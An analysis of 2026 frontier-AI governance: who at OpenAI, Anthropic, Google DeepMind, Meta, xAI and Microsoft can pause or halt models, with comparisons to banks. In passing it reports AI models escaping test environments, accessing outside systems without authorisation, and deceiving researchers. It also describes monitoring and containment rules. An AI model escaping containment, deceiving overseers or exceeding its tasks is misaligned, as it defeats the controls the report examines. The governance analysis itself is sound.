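| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' internal tests | OpenAI never released it; GPT-6.2 Astra came later |

Appendix B assigned each of these decisions to Altman or a delegate. OpenAI hasn't disclosed who ordered or ended the July and August pauses, and it isn't publicly known who made the September decisions. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the summer's measures to reporters but may not have ordered them.

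The earliest pause received little attention. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used those failures to build better tests. The pause concerned internal use, which may be why Fortune counted the later measures as the company's first pause.

The next pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had classed its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's own framework, that rating called for protection against the model itself misbehaving in large-scale internal use. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that, after the incident, some outside experts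 doubted OpenAI had put this protection in place properly. If they were right, the framework already required someone to act before the incident.

The board's role is also best documented here. OpenAI (2026) reported that the SSC was overseeing the review of the incident, and that managers regularly briefed the committee on the new restrictions and their impact. The SSC and SAG were also due to consider the results under the framework. The committee therefore knew about the restrictions' effects while they were in force, but there is no record of whether it requested them, approved them or only heard about them after they were imposed.

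### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. A model with such abilities could, roughly, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements.

OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, as the Frontier Governance Framework explains. On that approach, its commitment to halt development applied from 7 August. But the halt was to last only until OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, and its 7 August announcement listed stricter controls. The condition for ending the halt was arguably met on the day the halt began.

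The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticised this condition as circular, because OpenAI halts until it has specified safeguards that meet a standard it has never published. The review goes to the SSC, and outsiders learn nothing even if everyone follows the procedure. The objection is a good one, because the framework's appendix on safeguards gives examples for High but none for Critical. Nobody outside the company could tell beforehand which safeguards would be enough.

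OpenAI did publish evidence afterwards, in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), which confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

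These are large improvements, but they don't show whether 91.5% was enough, because OpenAI had set no public pass mark. The company also initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Outsiders can assess this restriction more easily than a refusal rate.

When OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical, it had already restarted the largest training run, on 28 August, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Astra was therefore only a possible Critical model during the main part of the pause, and OpenAI confirmed the classification at the same time as it found the model safe enough to release. OpenAI was right to act before it was certain, but it has yet to show what it would do with a model that was definitely Critical and lacked adequate safeguards.

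OpenAI did not mention the board or the SSC when it announced the finding on 7 August, explained the pauses on 18 August or cleared Astra on 1 September. Managers had been briefing the committee since July, so the directors may have been closely involved, but the record doesn't show whether they were.

The cost is nearly as hard to establish. OpenAI referred to great cost and delays without giving a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate excludes the idle training runs. OpenAI had announced no release date for Astra, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. At most 27 days of the delay fell between the finding and the release.

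The pause was also partial, since smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described ways in which OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing down, and added that "neither is stopping". OpenAI's leaders thus accepted a real loss of research time but kept the revenue-producing business running. This is some evidence that they will use the power to pause, though withdrawing a popular product would be a harder test.

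### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

On 18 August OpenAI also described a rule that gives people well below the chief executive a reason to stop a model. Automated monitors watch a model's activity and are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a monitor finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

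The word "conclusively" means that people who want to continue a run at OpenAI have to prove their case, whereas at a bank that breaches a recovery indicator, someone has to argue for action. If nobody knows what is happening, the run stops. The teams can also pause a run without persuading an executive who may be asleep or reluctant. OpenAI can use such a rule because a paused run is easy to restart.

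The rule applies to reinforcement learning and to tests with tools, for all models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the monitoring extends to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would take roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described this as a fifth of the machine. That is too high if it means a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, since much of that isn't under this monitoring.

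In its description, OpenAI only "expects" a pause, which is weaker than ordering one. The research team helps judge whether an alarm is false, and may include the people whose run is at stake. OpenAI didn't explain what happens if research calls the alarm false and security disagrees. A sensible reading is that a disputed alarm isn't conclusively false, so the run should stop, but staff working overnight would find a written rule much easier to act on. OpenAI also didn't say who may restart the activity.

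### The September halt

On 20 September, an internal model got outside its restricted training environment. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The system should then have shut down the run automatically, but it didn't, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

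If this was a highest-priority alert, the teams should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the start, and they missed that deadline by roughly two hours. Nobody is known to have refused to stop the model. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, the staff had all the authority they needed but didn't know they needed to use it, a fault that a drill can expose.

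Less than a week later, OpenAI announced a wider halt. It stopped training and testing its most capable models and running them with tools. Work would resume once the company had checked its repairs and finished further tests in which people or models try to break the defences. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved and to start a fresh run instead. Unlike an ordinary pause, this meant giving up the computing time already spent on the model.

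These conditions are clearer than the ones in the framework, since staff can check whether a set of tests is finished. They still don't specify who judges the results. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes the company's stronger containment and the resumption of frontier training. It is not publicly known who gave the final permission, what the halt cost in total, or whether the SSC took part.

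*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), published in November by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now trains models offline and stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, the company can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the new mechanism works, it fixes the mechanical failure in September, but it doesn't make anyone quicker to give the order.

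### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest refusal to release a model came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

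OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Customers would probably have paid for it, so giving it up is better evidence of restraint than a delay with no known launch date. But the decision was easier because OpenAI already had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. The gap in the product line was also fairly short, since the research group Epoch AI published test results for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

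A chief executive who cared only about sales might have made the same choice, because a business doesn't want an agent that lies about its work and opens applications without permission. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but SAG considered dangerous. OpenAI has published no such case, nor any example of the leadership releasing a model against SAG's advice or of the board reversing the leadership's decision.

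OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra didn't reverse the September decision, because Astra was a different model. As with any frontier model, in principle SAG had to review it and the chief executive or a delegate had to approve it. It is not publicly known what SAG advised or whether the SSC reviewed the decision.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were now reaching levels that the company had only imagined when it wrote most of the text in 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the April 2025 version is still the latest public statement of who decides. There is no public sign that the rewrite has moved any power between SAG, the chief executive and the board.

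The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level under the old text. OpenAI therefore had to work out its Critical safeguards while also trying to finish and release the model, a pressure that writing the plan in advance is supposed to avoid.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the protections the company uses at each stage from research to public release. A more significant change may come from *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument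 about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard aspirational and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

Requiring a safety case would extend the logic of the 30-minute rule to whole training runs. At present, a run generally continues unless SAG or a worried researcher finds a reason to stop it and argues for doing so. Under the new rule, the team that wanted to continue would have to justify continuing. The rule's effect would depend largely on who accepts the safety case. Under the current Appendix B, that would again be the chief executive or a delegate, and the delegate could be the executive in charge of the run.

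## Who may halt a model at Anthropic?

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, two people decide whether to go ahead with a model: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate can make the same decision alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Under the policy, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months on all models in public use and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. The "CEO and RSO [Responsible Scaling Officer] will make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term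 Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outsiders who elect most of the directors.

The two executives can't decide alone when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic then needs "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT", so either body could block the plan. But someone first has to conclude that this reasoning plays a "major role" in the decision, and Anthropic hasn't defined that phrase.

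Anthropic hasn't published a rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO either. The RSO's duties include approving decisions on development and release, so probably both must agree and either can block. If so, the RSO has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. The RSO has less power once a model is training or in use, because there is then no pending decision to block. The RSO would have to propose a halt and persuade the chief executive.

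### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have followed.

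The promise had an escape clause from the start. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe by developing AI recklessly. Version 2 widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals works much the same way.

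### What version 2 required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described in some detail what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. The chief executive and the RSO could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of protection. If no such measures would work, Anthropic had to take stronger steps:

- replace a model in public use with a less capable one, if the company couldn't adequately prevent misuse;
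- delete a model's weights, if it couldn't protect them from theft;
- pause the training of any new model that had become as capable as one whose security wasn't ready.

Anthropic expected to need the first two only rarely. They are still striking commitments, since either would cost far more than delaying a launch. Anthropic is not publicly known to have had to do any of the three.

Previously, the chief executive and the RSO decided whether a model had stayed below the danger thresholds and, if it hadn't, whether the safeguards were good enough. If they chose to proceed, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trust "before moving forward". Neither body had to consent, but the directors could object before the model was released. Under version 3.4, the two executives share their decision "promptly" after approving a Risk Report. This guarantee is weaker because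 the board could hear about a plan after staff have started carrying it out.

Under version 2.2, the RSO, acting alone, could also order a full round of tests on a model that didn't otherwise need one. If a model had fallen just short of a threshold, the RSO could also limit how much further Anthropic trained it until the ASL-3 measures were in place. Version 3.4 has no equivalent of this small power to stop training without the chief executive's agreement.

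Version 2.2 also committed Anthropic to run exercises for emergencies, including a pause in training. The best-prepared banks do something similar when they rehearse their recovery plans. Version 3.4 omits this commitment, although the company may still hold the exercises.

### The changes of 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and then revised it four times in less than five months.

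| Version | Date | Main effect on the power to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The RSO gets more duties, and the escape clause becomes wider |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | None on who decides |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general promise to pause and introduces Risk Reports |
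| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic states that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The trust gets regular briefings and a say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | None on who decides; the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons changes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | None on who decides; the threshold for automated AI research changes |

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise was that no company can control the danger alone. If a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against the most capable state-backed hackers is now one of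 the industry recommendations.

Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged the people assessing a model from admitting that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. One episode makes this concern plausible. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. Crossing it wouldn't necessarily have led to a pause, but Anthropic would have had to show in writing that it had reduced the risk from a model with harmful goals to an acceptable level.

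Critics replied that a promise is of little use if the company gives it up when it becomes expensive. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic, but still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators, while keeping it would have sent a warning that was believable because it was a sacrifice for the company, which might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but justifies going ahead anyway would attract much less attention.

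Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, despite the escape clause. They worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports. Still, they preferred the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honour. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

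That temptation exists under version 3 too, because Anthropic can still go ahead on the ground that its models add little risk. The board and the trust must now approve such a decision, which is an improvement on the escape clause. Competition is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but it is a weaker reason to give up Anthropic's earlier promise, which was already conditional.

### A duty to pause and a permission to pause

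After version 3.0 came out, some readers were unsure whether Anthropic still intended to pause under any conditions. Version 3.1 said that the company remained "free to take measures such as pausing" in any circumstances it thought appropriate. Anthropic said this had always been true and was now stated more clearly.

It was true, but a company hardly needs permission from its own policy to stop its work. Unlike a permission, a duty to pause means that the people inside the company who want to continue have to win the argument, rather than those who want to stop.

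Suppose a developer is training a model that, in about a month, will be able to speed up AI research dramatically. The security team needs three months to protect the model's weights from foreign intelligence services. Under a policy like version 2, the company has promised not to train such a model without adequate safeguards, so training should stop for two months. An executive who wants to continue has to find an equally good temporary measure, use the escape clause, or persuade the board to change the policy. Each option leaves a record, and the last two would be embarrassing.

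Under a policy like version 3.4, training continues unless the people in charge decide to stop it. The head of security can still ask for a pause and may get one, but now has no rule to cite. The people in charge weigh the request against a launch date, a budget and a rival's latest model, and they break no promise if they let training continue.

Unlike a permission, a duty also lets outsiders see when a company falls short. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own deadline. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The lapse was trivial and the explanation reasonable, but people could judge both because Anthropic had set itself a deadline.

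Still, a duty can be badly designed, because its drafters have to predict which dangers will matter. A company that follows an outdated rule may stop the wrong work. How firmly a duty binds a company also depends on the procedure for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This procedure is stricter than OpenAI's, but Anthropic's board could still give up its 2023 promise without the trust's consent.

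Version 3.4 keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

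These duties apply when a pause would hurt Anthropic least, because its rivals are either far behind or just as careful. In a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation that originally worried Anthropic, the company has no such duty and says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The July revision also makes the duties slightly harder to trigger. Anthropic doesn't count a model as doubling the pace of progress if AI tools are only keeping progress steady while other sources of improvement run out. This makes some sense because the company wants to detect a runaway acceleration, but it gives people who want to continue one more argument that the threshold is still some way off.

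### What the trust can do

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some power over the company to people who don't profit from it. Anthropic (2026) stated that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The trustees choose new trustees, and in July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

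Version 3.2 gave the trust three powers, none of which can stop a model:

- Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly on Risk Reports, including model training, test results and safeguards. They learn more, but can't order anything on the basis of what they learn.
- The trustees may request an outside review of a Risk Report or part of one. The review may be public or private, and Anthropic doesn't have to follow its recommendations.
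- The trustees must approve the outside reviewers. They can reject one who seems too friendly to the company, but rejecting a reviewer doesn't hold up a release.

An outside review could also come out more than a month after the executives approved the plan it criticises. Under the standard procedure, Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but hasn't committed to this.

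The trust can block a plan by withholding approval, but only if the executives' case for it rests heavily on a comparison with Anthropic's rivals. Version 3.0 introduced this power. If Anthropic concludes instead that the risk from its models is low in absolute terms, the trustees have no vote, even if they think the conclusion is wrong.

The reviews could still matter indirectly, because trustees who read a damning one can consider it when they next choose directors, and the chief executive will know this. But choosing directors takes months or years to affect the company, and a dispute about a release may last a week.

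### Who could remove an officer who called a halt?

When it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed how it would divide control of the company. Seven co-founders belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single special share. Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* that this share carries 50.1% of the vote, so the public can't outvote Amodei and the other six. Dina (2026) noted in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group excludes Mann, whom Anthropic still regards as a co-founder.

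*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the founders' majority applies to general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The founders lose their special vote after 90 days with fewer than three of them in Founder LLC. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. A month earlier, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported a plan to give employees a class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

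The arrangement affects people who call a halt quite differently depending on who they are:

| Who calls for the halt | Who could remove that person | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | The employee's managers | Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy |
| The RSO | Probably the chief executive | The board could intervene |
| The chief executive | The board | The trust elects most of the directors |
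| A majority of the directors | Mainly the trust, which fills most of the seats | The trustees have no shares that would fall in value |

The RSO's position is the least clear. The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses that person, the length of the term, or the grounds for dismissal. A chief executive can normally reassign senior staff. Unless the board has reserved the power to replace the RSO, Amodei could presumably replace one who refused to approve a release, and the new officer could then approve it.

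An RSO who expected this could go to the directors first. Anthropic must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach of the policy that creates a material safety risk. But a chief executive who replaces the RSO hasn't obviously breached the policy. Nor has one who releases a model that the RSO considers too dangerous, if a new RSO has signed the approval. The directors would have to step in because they thought the decision was wrong, and they would have to do it quickly. (Banks have special protections for their chief risk officers, which a later section compares with those of AI developers.)

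The chief executive is much safer, because ordinary investors who lose money from a pause can't vote Amodei out, and no one, including the founders, can elect a majority of the board without the trust. Amodei could therefore stop a profitable model without much fear of a shareholder revolt. Someone who wants to stop a model that Amodei wants to release gets little help from this structure and needs the directors' support.

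The weakest point may be that the trust's powers could be amended. If shareholders could amend them with the founders' votes, the people the trust is meant to restrain would have some influence over how long it can restrain them. The protection therefore depends on who else has to agree to an amendment.

### A co-founder as Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has chosen its Responsible Scaling Officers from among its founders. Sam McCandlish held the post first. Jared Kaplan, also the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. The current policy doesn't name the officer.

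There is a good case for choosing a founder. Amodei would find it harder to ignore or dismiss someone who helped to start the company than a manager hired from outside. A founder can go straight to the other founders and directors, understands the research, and is probably rich enough not to depend on the salary. A founder who lost the job of RSO wouldn't necessarily lose their place in Founder LLC. Under version 2.2, the officer was expected to review major contracts and ensure that safety work had enough resources, and a junior compliance officer might struggle to do this in a company full of powerful researchers.

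The argument against relying on a founder is that they also have a lot to lose from a pause. Much of their wealth is in the company's shares, and much of their reputation depends on the company. Lichtenberg reported that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This reduces their personal gain, but they would still have large fortunes, and the causes they favour would benefit from a high share price. A founder who has worked closely with the chief executive for years may also find it harder to refuse openly.

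The problem is worse if the officer also runs research. A chief science officer who serves as RSO may have to decide whether to stop a project they helped to plan. Banks try to avoid this conflict by keeping their risk function separate. Anthropic recognises part of the problem by requiring staff reports about the RSO's own conduct to go to at least one director, but that rule covers misconduct and wouldn't catch an honest officer who is too optimistic about a project.

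A founder seems a good choice for getting the company to take safety work seriously, but a poor one for checking the other founders. An officer who had a founder's standing, ran no research and could be dismissed only by the board would keep most of a founder's advantages.

### The decisions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic had already paid to train the model, but it gave up sales to the wider public, at least for a time.

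The decision supports the case for permissions, because Anthropic held the model back without a duty to do so. Version 3 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had removed an earlier reference to them. A company that held back models only when its policy required it might therefore have released this one. The episode doesn't show how the RSO, the board or the trust would have fared if Amodei had wanted to go ahead, because there is no sign that he did.

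Four months later, Anthropic used the same freedom to carry on. On 14 August it published a 186-page report and said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI announced its own pauses four days later. Axios noted that this reversed the companies' usual roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public.

Anthropic may have been right, because its models and safeguards differed from OpenAI's. But its conclusion depended on staff following the safeguards, and its record that summer was mixed. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet. Anthropic could fairly say that its models, unlike OpenAI's, hadn't escaped from a closed environment, but the accidental connection is less reassuring. Andrew Freedman, who heads the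 AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour internally.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed new laws for AI developers. The essay says the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". It lists Anthropic's own steps as voluntary actions, so for now holding a model back depends on the company's willingness.

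The pause covered only general release. It came at a convenient time, three weeks after a major launch, when Anthropic had new products to sell and less need to launch more. Anthropic's *Announcements* shows that the company introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company began promoting its share sale the next day.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, while the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The rise may have had other causes, or investors may have expected a short delay. Even so, a pause that coincides with a share price rise is a weak test of whether Anthropic's leaders would accept a large loss. A stronger test would be a long halt in training while a rival took the lead, or an RSO's refusal to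 approve a model that the chief executive wanted to sell. Neither is publicly known to have happened.

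## How do other AI developers divide the power, and how do they compare with banks?

OpenAI and Anthropic both specify which posts can decide whether a model goes ahead. Other large developers are often vaguer. Meta names two executives, Microsoft refers to a group of executives, Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an unnamed "governance function", and xAI names nobody.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, including those four and Amazon. In all five, the models come from one part of a much larger business.

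### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-maker

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case before its release, and the company can release it only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the same condition applies to high-risk uses inside the company.

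The framework doesn't identify this function, but Google's (2026) update on its AI work describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". The forum is probably the governance function for releases. It is less clear who decides on risky internal uses.

Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added a short paragraph on governance, which states that Google has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has escalation procedures. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and objected that the company still relied on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The criticism is fair, because an employee who wanted to stop a release would learn from the section that an escalation procedure exists, but not who the concern would go to. Google's internal documents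 may well be more specific.

Google DeepMind requires protection for a model's weights, but not safeguards against misuse, before it develops the model further. A training run could therefore become unacceptable in principle. But the company may judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, and it assigns nobody to stop the run if security is inadequate. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals at least requires a public acknowledgement, which Google DeepMind doesn't require.

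### Meta's two executives

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, gives the power to a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk. Together they rate the danger a model would pose without safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. The rating determines what Meta must do before release.

Meta describes the release decision in two ways that don't quite agree. In one passage, the Chief AI Officer "or" the director decides whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards. In another, release requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the director couldn't approve a model alone. Neither passage lets the director block a release that the Chief AI Officer wants, and the Chief AI Officer supervises the director and controls the director's staff and budget. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in a stronger position because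 that officer's agreement is probably necessary.

Meta does have one rule that holds back a model without anyone having to object. Staff give the model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If it succeeds at least 75% of the time in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and delays the planned deployment until staff have run more realistic tests. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Meta also requires a risk review for every new launch across the company, which could presumably delay a model.

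Meta's board oversees the company's compliance with product rules and regulations but has no part in decisions about particular models. An employee's concerns would not necessarily reach the board either, because under a reporting procedure that Meta is still developing, all reports end up with the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director. The Chief AI Officer would therefore receive any report, possibly anonymous, that he or she had wrongly approved a model. Anthropic avoids this conflict of interest by sending complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one director of the company.

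Meta's rules also cover training, but Meta softened them in 2026. Under the original framework of February 2025, a critical rating meant "Stop". It now means "Develop with Mitigations", and work may continue if Meta judges the catastrophic risks acceptable. Meta also made high and critical ratings easier to reach, so more models may trigger the rules. A model used to qualify mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now it generally qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to one.

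The new version is clearer about who is responsible. In its earlier framework, Meta had referred only to "senior decision-makers".

### xAI's strict rule without a decision-maker

xAI (2026), in the June version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, promises to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". This is a broad commitment, since it covers training as well as release. But xAI doesn't state who determines what is acceptable, and it mentions no committee, board or named executive with the power to decide.

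xAI doesn't say who may order a shutdown. It assigns risks to "risk owners", who must reduce them and watch for incidents, but it doesn't identify the owners or give them the power to stop anything. If letting a system run would unjustifiably raise a risk, the company "may" shut it down temporarily until it has worked out a narrower response.

The previous version, from xAI (2025), made the risk owners responsible for auditing whether the company followed the framework, so they would have been checking their own work. The June version improves on this by assigning the checking to legal and compliance reviews. However, xAI also dropped two numerical limits on release, which required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. The honesty limit was lenient, but an employee could point to it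 without knowing who was in charge.

Knowing who is in charge at xAI has also become harder. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and a month later Elon Musk said he was rebuilding it from the ground up. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a gradual exodus. When so many people leave, staff can't rely on custom to know whom to call, so a written rule becomes more valuable. Without one, the decision to pause or wind down presumably falls to Musk or whoever is running the project.

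### Microsoft's promise to pause

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shares its title with an OpenAI document but sets out a different procedure. Staff recommend a release to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. Staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. The officers must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out everything the model can do.

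Microsoft makes a plainer promise to pause than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. If it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods have improved enough to do so. It also tests for early signs of dangerous abilities during the initial training, so a warning could come while training can still be stopped. Microsoft assigns the decision about deployment to its Executive Officers, but it doesn't specify who would order a pause in training or who would judge that the methods had improved enough.

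Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the framework, though neither has a stated power to block a model. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Responsible AI Council, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, with quarterly oversight meetings. The people who run the programme also meet regularly with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee to give it "visibility into progress".

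### When the developer is one division of a large company

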